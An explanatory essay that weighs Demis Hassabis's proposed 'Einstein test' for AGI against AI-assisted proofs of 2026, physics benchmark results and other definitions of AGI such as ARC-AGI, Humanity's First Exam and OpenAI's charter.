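Researchers disagreed somewhat about how new the model's ideas were. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said that it had failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature. The number theorist Arul Shankar was more impressed and said that current models can have "original ingenious ideas." According to 张, Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions instead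 of searching by brute force. But he also says that, unlike Einstein, the model combined ideas already in the literature.

Mullainathan's contrast with Einstein is less sharp for special relativity, since precursors of both postulates had already been published. The Erdős result seems to be good evidence that a model can connect distant fields. It is also evidence against Wolf's worry about yes-men, because it went against a conjecture that most experts believed.

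In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the answer. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, think other number systems worth exploring and know the relevant number theory well. Few people were likely to meet all these conditions, but a model with great patience and broad technical knowledge could.

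### Measuring how surprising an idea is

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead. He writes in the same collection that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He does not claim that this is what happened.

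Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His rough formula is

difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

where k is the length of the shortest sufficient set of hints, in bits, and t is the time needed to finish the proof with them. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sets. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand sets to try, and 30 bits mean about a billion.

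For the Erdős problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint takes one bit to write down, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because hardly anyone expected it to help. For example, a mathematician who gave the conjecture a 1% chance of being false would gain log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, from learning that it is false.

The same method could help score an Einstein test if an examiner recorded how many hints a machine needed. A hint as short as "Observers may disagree about time" would have astonished most physicists in 1901. The Erdős problem was easier in one respect, because anyone asked whether a conjecture is true knows that it may be false. A physicist asked how the Earth moves through the ether may never consider that there is no ether.

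### More problems solved in the autumn

In September OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists this problem among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. It adds that the people prompting the agents sometimes had no formal mathematical expertise, so the human contribution to the mathematics can be very small.

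In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the American mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply for a moment, and the conjecture specifies how much smoother they must look when averaged over a short time. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming finds the best value of one quantity while keeping others within limits, such as the lowest cost of a diet that contains enough of every nutrient. Efficient algorithms had existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they took could grow with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Stephen Smale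 had included finding such an algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

Researchers had therefore defined exactly what would count as success in each case. The models may have needed new ideas to succeed, but they did not have to change what the question meant, as Einstein did when he redefined "simultaneous".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 25 primes up to 100 and 37,607,912,018 up to a trillion, and a standard formula predicts such counts closely. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function, but if true, it also limits the formula's error. For the count up to a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000.

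Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had planned since he was a student to attempt the Riemann hypothesis eventually. According to VentureBeat, he and Claude found the proof in about six weeks. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work.

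The starting point was a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove a related theorem about finite number systems. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that had a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

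Stepanov could check for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but Alpöge needed a method that worked for whole numbers, which have no derivative in the ordinary sense. He and Claude had two promising ideas in a simplified problem, one of them new, and he looked for a setting where they would also work for primes. This led them to theta lifts, known operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in a chain would take the place of one repeated zero.

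Claude then suggested that the chain should have √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge says this step is the most likely to amaze other mathematicians. He admits that by then he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

On this account, Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction, and Claude supplied an important idea and much of the technical work. General relativity had a similar division of labor, since Einstein knew what kind of theory he wanted and Grossmann found the mathematics for it. Claude's contribution seems to have gone well beyond Grossmann's. But the account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. It is good evidence that a model can contribute a deep idea to a long project, but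 weaker evidence of how much credit each of them deserves.

### Checking a proof nobody has fully read

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own check at the University of Waterloo, which had four parts:

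1. Lean compiled all 175,187 files.
2. Lean listed every assumption behind the final theorems and found only its three standard axioms.
3. Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a step is valid, accepted every file.
4. A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. It passed Rubinstein's checks too, including a run with six kernels.

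These checks establish that the theorem is true, but people are still working out why. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Mathematicians cannot judge how many of the concepts are new until they can read the whole argument.

A computer also cannot tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians confirmed that the statement matched a version they had already examined. The match was less certain for another result from November, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some algebraic quantities are much harder to compute than others. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had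 judged whether its formal statements matched the informal ones.

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a theory is true, because that takes observations. Marcela Carena, director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, makes this point in a November 2026 report by the Greek news site Newpost. She says a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature.

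### Calculations in physics

AI is now very good at physics problems with definite answers. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists and gave them to five AI agents without hints. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web, at an average cost of $2.33.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
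|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists found that the errors were in their own solutions.

Many of the problems were variations on recent papers. One contributor took a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the four-dimensional version. The agent had to find or recall the original method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Chandra and colleagues call such problems "turn-the-crank" research because the techniques already exist.

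The models scored about as well without web access, which suggests that they had memorized much of the physics literature. A model with a 1901 cutoff could not have memorized later work, so these scores probably overstate how well the same system would do in an Einstein test.

No agent solved the 50th problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. That is closer to finding a theory than the other problems are, because it requires working backwards from the result to the law. One problem is weak evidence, though, particularly as its solution depends on a slightly unusual reading of the question.

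The Yale-led regrading of physics benchmarks supports the same conclusion. News reports mentioned 250 rechecked answers, but these came from only four of the six benchmarks. Across all six, Ansari, Sun and colleagues attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). One correct answer had scored zero because the model wrote the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18.

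OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, before the corrections and 87.5% after them. The two scores do not cover exactly the same questions, but repairs to the questions explain little of the increase. The model had already scored 82.6% on 56 of the original problems when the team graded it against answers that the team's own physicists had derived.

The same team also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of them and made considerably less progress than on mathematics. This result is more relevant to the Einstein test than the benchmark scores are.

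### From a calculation to a theory

Someone who already has Einstein's final equations only has to calculate the extra turn in Mercury's orbit, but a physicist in 1911 first had to decide whether Newton's law was at fault and then invent a replacement.

Chandra and colleagues describe research in similar terms. Physicists construct theories, decide what questions to ask about them and turn those questions into calculations. Only the last stage produces a problem that a benchmark can score. In the team's experience, agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents focus on details that people would find uninteresting. The team says it cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences, so this is only moderate evidence.

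John Sous of Yale, one of the physicists behind the regrading, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he told The News International that interesting physics begins when people encounter something confusing and build a model to explain it. He called this "very artistic" and said it was not yet clear whether AI could do research from beginning to end.

### Has an AI proposed a new principle?

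Two results from November come closest to passing the test. In one, Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked with GPT-6 Astra on defining the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, on a grid of points instead of continuous space. This is difficult because the weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and simple grids produce unwanted partner particles of the opposite handedness. Craig supplied a strategy, and the model led the detailed proof work. According to VentureBeat, he calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". It would make an existing theory more mathematically rigorous without adding a new physical principle.

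Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity is more ambitious. Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, developed it with GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens. The 83-page paper covers gravity in space without matter and builds the theory from light cones, the paths that light can take to or from an event. Chandrasekaran claims that the theory recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole.

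Those are sensible requirements for a theory of quantum gravity, but meeting them is weaker evidence than explaining Mercury's orbit was for Einstein, because astronomers had measured the orbit and nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. It is also unclear whether its central idea came from Chandrasekaran or the model.

The table compares these two cases with the two best-documented mathematical results.

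| Result | Who posed the problem | Who chose the approach | What was new | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős conjecture | Erdős | The model | A known branch of number theory applied to geometry | Mathematicians read the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | A long chain of theta lifts; the rest is hard to judge yet | Computers checked every step in Lean |
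| Standard Model on a grid | Physicists, decades ago | Craig | A mathematical definition for an existing theory | Partly in Lean; major questions remain open |
| Quantum gravity | Physicists, decades ago | Unclear | Possibly a new framework | No experimental test; physicists dispute it |

### Does solving a problem count if someone else posed it?

Hassabis has said that solving a conjecture is not enough, because coming up with one is harder. In an interview that Sina published in June 2026, a few weeks after the Erdős result, he again described asking questions as the next hurdle for AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) noted in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been answers to problems Erdős posed. The later proofs also solved existing problems.

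Hassabis does not appear to have said publicly what the November proofs mean for his test. His co-founder Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, responded to that month's events on 25 November by bringing forward an AGI forecast he had held for nearly two decades, VentureBeat reports.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the demand that AI pose new questions is unfair. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he describes a colleague who said AI lacks real creativity because no AI has posed a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that a problem takes years to gain that kind of prestige, while the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. He also accuses his colleague of moving the goalposts.

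He is right about prestige. A fairer test would be whether experts choose to work on an AI's questions soon after seeing them. But the charge of moving the goalposts does not apply to Hassabis, who was already asking for new hypotheses in January 2025, well before these proofs.

A better reply to Hassabis is that Einstein also worked on known puzzles, such as the Earth's motion through the ether and Mercury's orbit. Hard proofs can also require new concepts, as the chain of theta lifts suggests. Examiners supply the opening question in the test that Benrimoh and colleagues designed, so the proofs of 2026 are relevant evidence that an AI could find an answer.

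But Einstein also changed the questions he started with. He stopped asking how to detect motion through the ether and asked why absolute rest should matter. For general relativity, he worked on a difference in falling speeds that other physicists ignored and that was too small to measure. None of the 2026 proofs required the AI to reject its question, because a conjecture has to keep its meaning while someone proves or disproves it. Hassabis's distinction therefore still matters, although the important skill may be seeing that a familiar question is the wrong one, rather than inventing a question from nothing.

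### What remains of "clearly can't"

Hassabis's literal claim still stands, because no system trained only on the physics of 1901 has found special relativity. The discoveries of 2026 do not directly contradict it, since the models that made them were trained on modern mathematics and physics. But the discoveries weaken several of the reasons for thinking that a system limited to the physics of 1901 would fail.

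Errors in long derivations are much less of a concern than they were in May, at least where software such as Lean can catch them. A model can also go against expert opinion and bring in mathematics from a distant field. A current model could plausibly find the field equations if it were given Einstein's equivalence principle and the goal of a theory that works in any coordinates. That task took Einstein and Grossmann years.

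It is much less certain that a model would, without a hint, think of extending the equivalence principle to light or giving up absolute time. The proofs contain new ideas, but each had a fixed target, and the agents still have no comparable success in physics. In May, it was reasonable to say that models "clearly" can't do the whole task. By December, that was too strong for the mathematical part, and "probably can't" would be closer to the evidence for the choice of new physical assumptions.

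## How the test compares with other definitions of AGI

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes the Einstein test as a way to recognize it. He has not said whether passing is necessary, sufficient or only strong evidence. Passing is sufficient in Asia Business Daily's quotation, but 程 treats it as necessary, writing that only a system that passes deserves the "G" in AGI. The phrase "true test" in the Indian Institute of Science's transcript could mean any of the three.

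In Hassabis's definition, "the full range of human abilities" could mean what most adults can do or everything that any human has ever done. Only the second reading includes discovering relativity. Hassabis seems to intend that reading, since he has also asked for a machine Picasso or Mozart. If so, the ability to make Einstein's discovery is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, because a system could have it and lack some other human ability. A system with the ability might also fail the test because it had too little old text to learn from.

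Passing would be strong evidence of the other abilities if they occurred together, as they do to some extent in people. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and that many researchers attribute this to a single underlying factor. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, however, thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence and that some abilities work against each other. For example, young children's minds change readily, which makes them fast learners but poor long-term planners.

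Whoever is right about people, a machine's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. AlphaGo could play Go better than anyone but do nothing else. A physicist who discovered relativity could almost certainly read a street sign, but an examiner could not assume that a machine that discovered it could do the same.

### Consistency and Humanity's First Exam

Hassabis often complains about jagged intelligence, meaning that a system does very well at some hard tasks but fails at easier ones. In November 2026 his company published a test of it, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

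The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones, and the models had four tries at each question. To pass a family, a model had to answer correctly all 16 times, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). No model passed every family. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

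Those figures also give a clue about the kind of mistake. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The best models did far better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

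Poor visual perception matters for Hassabis's definition of AGI but not much for the Einstein test. A machine could misread neon signs and still do good physics, just as a blind physicist can.

The exam also probably makes models look worse at easy questions than they are. Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, keeping the original question they wrote for each family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. People make careless mistakes too, and someone who made one on every hundredth easy question, on average, would get 16 in a row right about 85% of the time, roughly the same as the top five models. Hassabis's demand for consistency makes sense if he means that a system should be no more erratic than a person, but humans would also fail if he means that it should never get an easy question wrong.

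### Breadth and performance

Google DeepMind had an earlier and quite different way of measuring progress. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the company, including its co-founder Shane Legg, proposed a scale with two dimensions, how general a system is and how well it performs. Above "No AI" there are five levels:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
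| Competent | At least as good as the middle of the range of skilled adults |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI. Scientific American points out that they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master before it counts as general. The Einstein test requires performance above the Virtuoso level of their scale in theoretical physics and does not assess any other subject.

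In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues tried to fill in the missing tasks. Their standard is a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, several kinds of memory, vision and hearing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the gap that Hassabis described as a goldfish brain. Few well-educated adults could have discovered relativity, so a system could score 100% on this definition and still fail the Einstein test.

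In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own framework, which compares a system with a sample of adults on ten abilities, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. This measures Hassabis's "full range" much more directly than the Einstein test does, though a typical sample of adults will not include anyone of Einstein's ability.

### Work

OpenAI's charter, its mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition has the advantage of being about something that affects everyone. But the charter does not specify who decides whether a system qualifies, or how to count the work. Nursing, cooking and building are economically valuable, and a system that runs only on a computer can't do them. Whether office work amounts to "most" may depend on whether work is counted by jobs or by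 wages.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test for something similar. In his Turing-AGI Test, described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), a judge designs several days of work for a system that has a computer with a web browser and video calls. The judge might, for example, train the system as a call center operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

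Ng keeps the task secret until the test begins. He argues that AI teams end up tuning their models to any published set of questions, at least indirectly, and that a fixed set measures only "one narrow sliver of intelligence." Both criticisms apply to Hassabis's test, since everyone knows what the machine is supposed to find. But Ng's test would need many judges and many jobs, because a judge who tries one job learns little about the thousands of others.

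Ng and Hassabis define AGI in nearly the same way, but they disagree about which human the machine has to match. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. Taken literally, this would require an AI to pass the Einstein test, since discovering relativity is an intellectual task that a human has done. But Ng compares the machine with a competent employee.

Ng's test takes its name from the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ng says that in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran Turing's test for years, imitating human typing errors did more to fool the judges than intelligence did. Benrimoh and colleagues also consider Turing's test outdated, because a language model can talk convincingly by imitation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen,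 judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a character, but hardly anyone concluded that it was AGI.

### Learning something new

The computer scientist François Chollet thinks that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. What counts for him is how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. His ARC-AGI tests therefore consist of puzzles that the system has not seen before. (They have nothing to do with the ARC-Challenge school science questions that researchers gave to the vintage models.)

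The first two versions of ARC-AGI used the colored grids that Zahavy cites. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the system into small interactive worlds where it has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also reports what each attempt costs, because its *Leaderboard* defines intelligence partly as solving problems efficiently.

Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks have risen very quickly. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 for about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Three months later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, though only with a special setup. In ARC Prize's competition on the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% in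 2025 to 91.25%.

In both ARC-AGI-3 and the Einstein test, memory is little use and nobody tells the system what kind of answer to look for. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore some evidence against the idea that AI can only answer questions that people have posed. The evidence is limited because a person designed each ARC-AGI-3 world with a way to win, and the system, unlike a physicist with a new theory, can try things and see what happens within seconds.

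A good score on these tests is not sufficient for AGI either. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and runs for 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. They note that this score would have been near the best entries of 2025, though those entries competed on a different, private set. Nobody would call such a program generally intelligent. Case and Danger describe the planned ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which sounds closer to what Hassabis is looking for.

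The table sets the tests and definitions side by side.

| Test or definition | What it measures | Human standard | Who judges | How current systems do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein test | Making a great discovery from earlier knowledge | Einstein | Hassabis does not say; Benrimoh and colleagues want a committee of experts | No strong system has taken it |
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Performance and breadth | Shares of skilled adults | Not specified | ChatGPT and Gemini rated "emerging" at the time |
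| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Scores on a set of tests | GPT-5 a little under 60% |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2026 | Ten cognitive abilities | A sample of adults | Scores on a set of tests | A profile for each system, not one score |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | People who do that work | Not specified | OpenAI's president thinks the company has reached AGI |
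| Turing-AGI Test | Learning and doing a job by computer | A skilled professional | A judge who designs the work | Ng gave no results when he proposed it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar interactive worlds | People new to those worlds | Automatic scoring | GPT-6 Astra 62.7%; GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with a special setup |
| Humanity's First Exam | Consistency on easy questions | What most people can answer | An answer key | GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4% |
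| Turing test | Passing for human in a typed chat | An ordinary person | The person chatting | GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time |

### OpenAI's claim of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company has not officially called Astra AGI.

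Brockman was also vague about what he was claiming. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apparently been blunter a few days before, telling a podcast that AGI was a "very poorly defined term" and more or less an "irrelevant marketing term." His remarks are reported in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that cites the Guardian.

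In October Hassabis was still forecasting that AGI was two to three years away. He and Brockman could hold these views while agreeing about what Astra can do. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects OpenAI's claim to the charter's definition, under which Astra is AGI if it does most paid work better than people. Someone who thinks it does can say that AGI has arrived and still accept that Astra sometimes gets easy questions wrong and has not invented an accepted theory of physics. Hassabis considers either of those facts a reason to say that it has not arrived.

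Definitions can move the date even further than that. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford said so in a 2023 essay, and he repeated the view to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in Scientific American two weeks after Astra's release. So two senior people at Google put the arrival of AGI at least five years apart. 程 reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said on a podcast that AGI was here now, but added that there was no chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia on their own.

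Brockman's claim looks weak even by the charter's standard. At the launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and booking a tennis court, and said it could lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. These tasks are useful to automate, but they are a small sample of the world's work, and Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew how reliably Astra would do such tasks in practice. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term AGI popular, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, but did them faster.

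Companies also have reasons to prefer one definition to another. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once included terms that depended on reaching AGI, so the definition affected money, though Brockman says this is no longer the case. Ng complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually rely on a much less demanding definition than the public has in mind. He says this misleads executives deciding what to invest in and students, some of whom avoid whole fields because they think AGI will soon make those fields pointless. Siegler similarly considers AGI a marketing term and thinks Brockman used it as one for the Astra launch.

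That charge does not fit Hassabis very well. His standard is about as high as anyone's, which delays when Google can announce that it has built AGI, and an OpenAI model came first on his company's exam for easy questions. This doesn't show that his standard is the right one.

### Is it a test of genius?

The most serious objection to the Einstein test is that almost no human could pass it. About 1.7 billion people were alive in 1905, and one of them published special relativity. If passing were the minimum for general intelligence, nearly everyone who has ever lived would fall short, including most professors of physics. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most adults could do that, so a machine that can't is missing an ability that most people have. Failing the Einstein test doesn't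 show such a gap, because most people would fail it too.

Benrimoh and colleagues had the same thought and first offered their version as a test for superintelligence, because discoveries like Einstein's go beyond what they call "normal" human intelligence. Musser makes the broader point that how intelligent a system is and how general it is are separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The Einstein test measures how capable a system is in one area, whereas the "general" in AGI refers to the range of things a system can do.

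The usual reply is that Einstein had a human brain, with the same basic design as everyone else's and no special evolution for physics. If AGI means a machine that can do what the human brain can do, then that includes what Einstein did. This fits Hassabis's view that the brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, and the view of Benrimoh and colleagues that the brain's design matters more than the amount of data.

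If the design is what matters, as this reply holds, a single failure shows very little, because most human brains would fail too. Suppose that a thousand physicists around 1905 knew enough to find special relativity and that one or two did. A machine design of equal ability would then succeed about once or twice in a thousand runs. The examiner would have to allow about a thousand runs and vary them, just as the physicists differed in what they had read and which problems bothered them.

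Someone who did not already know relativity would then have to pick out the right answer. Other physicists did this in 1905. Max Planck, for example, took up Einstein's theory within months, without being told it was correct. The fair equivalent would be to have other copies of the machine, with the same cutoff, read all the proposals and pick the best. A design whose copies could both produce the theory and recognize it would have done what the physicists of 1905 did together.

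The reply still does not show that a design incapable of this would lack general intelligence. If Einstein had died as a child and nobody had ever found general relativity, people would still have learned languages, raised children and run governments, and no one would say they lacked general intelligence. The objection therefore succeeds against the test as a minimum standard for AGI in the everyday sense, which Ng describes as being as intelligent as people and able to do most or all knowledge work. It does not succeed against Hassabis's own definition if he means everything a human brain can do, but he is then using "AGI" for something well above what most people mean by it and is likely to be misunderstood.

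The standard is less extreme than it sounds, for two reasons. First, as Benrimoh and colleagues note, the machine can draw on all the knowledge of the period, which no person could have read. With that advantage and no need to sleep, a machine of ordinary scientific ability might do better than an ordinary scientist. Second, because old text is scarce, the test partly measures how well a system learns from little data. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that today's models lack this ability, and that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. A model that found relativity after reading only what was in print by 1901 would largely meet his objection.

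### Two imagined systems

Suppose an AI system could do every office job, from bookkeeping to patent law, as well as a skilled professional, but failed the Einstein test. It would pass Ng's test, whichever job the judge chose, and would probably score very well on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter would depend on how much of the economy's valuable work is done in offices. It would not be AGI by Hassabis's definition, at least on the broader reading.

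"Every office job" includes theoretical physics, so this system would already write competent physics papers, as most physicists do for their whole careers without founding a new theory. It would differ from AGI, as Hassabis uses the term, as a good physicist differs from Einstein. That difference would hardly matter to a bookkeeper who had just lost a job to the system. A government that waited for a machine to pass the Einstein test before preparing for AGI's effects on employment would have waited far too long. Hassabis would presumably agree, since he wants governments to start preparing now.

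Suppose a model with a 1901 cutoff derives special relativity, gives up the ether and answers every follow-up question correctly, but cannot hold a job. We would first need to find out why, because being unfamiliar with modern offices is different from lacking intelligence. Its training data would not mention spreadsheets or email, but Einstein had never heard of them either, and he examined patents six days a week while he worked on the theory. Ng's test sensibly allows for this by training the candidate before the work begins.

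Suppose a model passed the Einstein test and then started an ordinary office job. If it learned the job in a few weeks, as a bright clerk from 1901 might, the test result would not conflict with Hassabis's definition of AGI. If it still forgot what a customer had said the day before, or kept misreading forms that any colleague could read, it would be a remarkable scientific instrument, but it would not meet his definition. An examiner who wanted to be sure would have to follow a pass with a wide set of cognitive tasks, some easy questions asked repeatedly, and a month of ordinary work.
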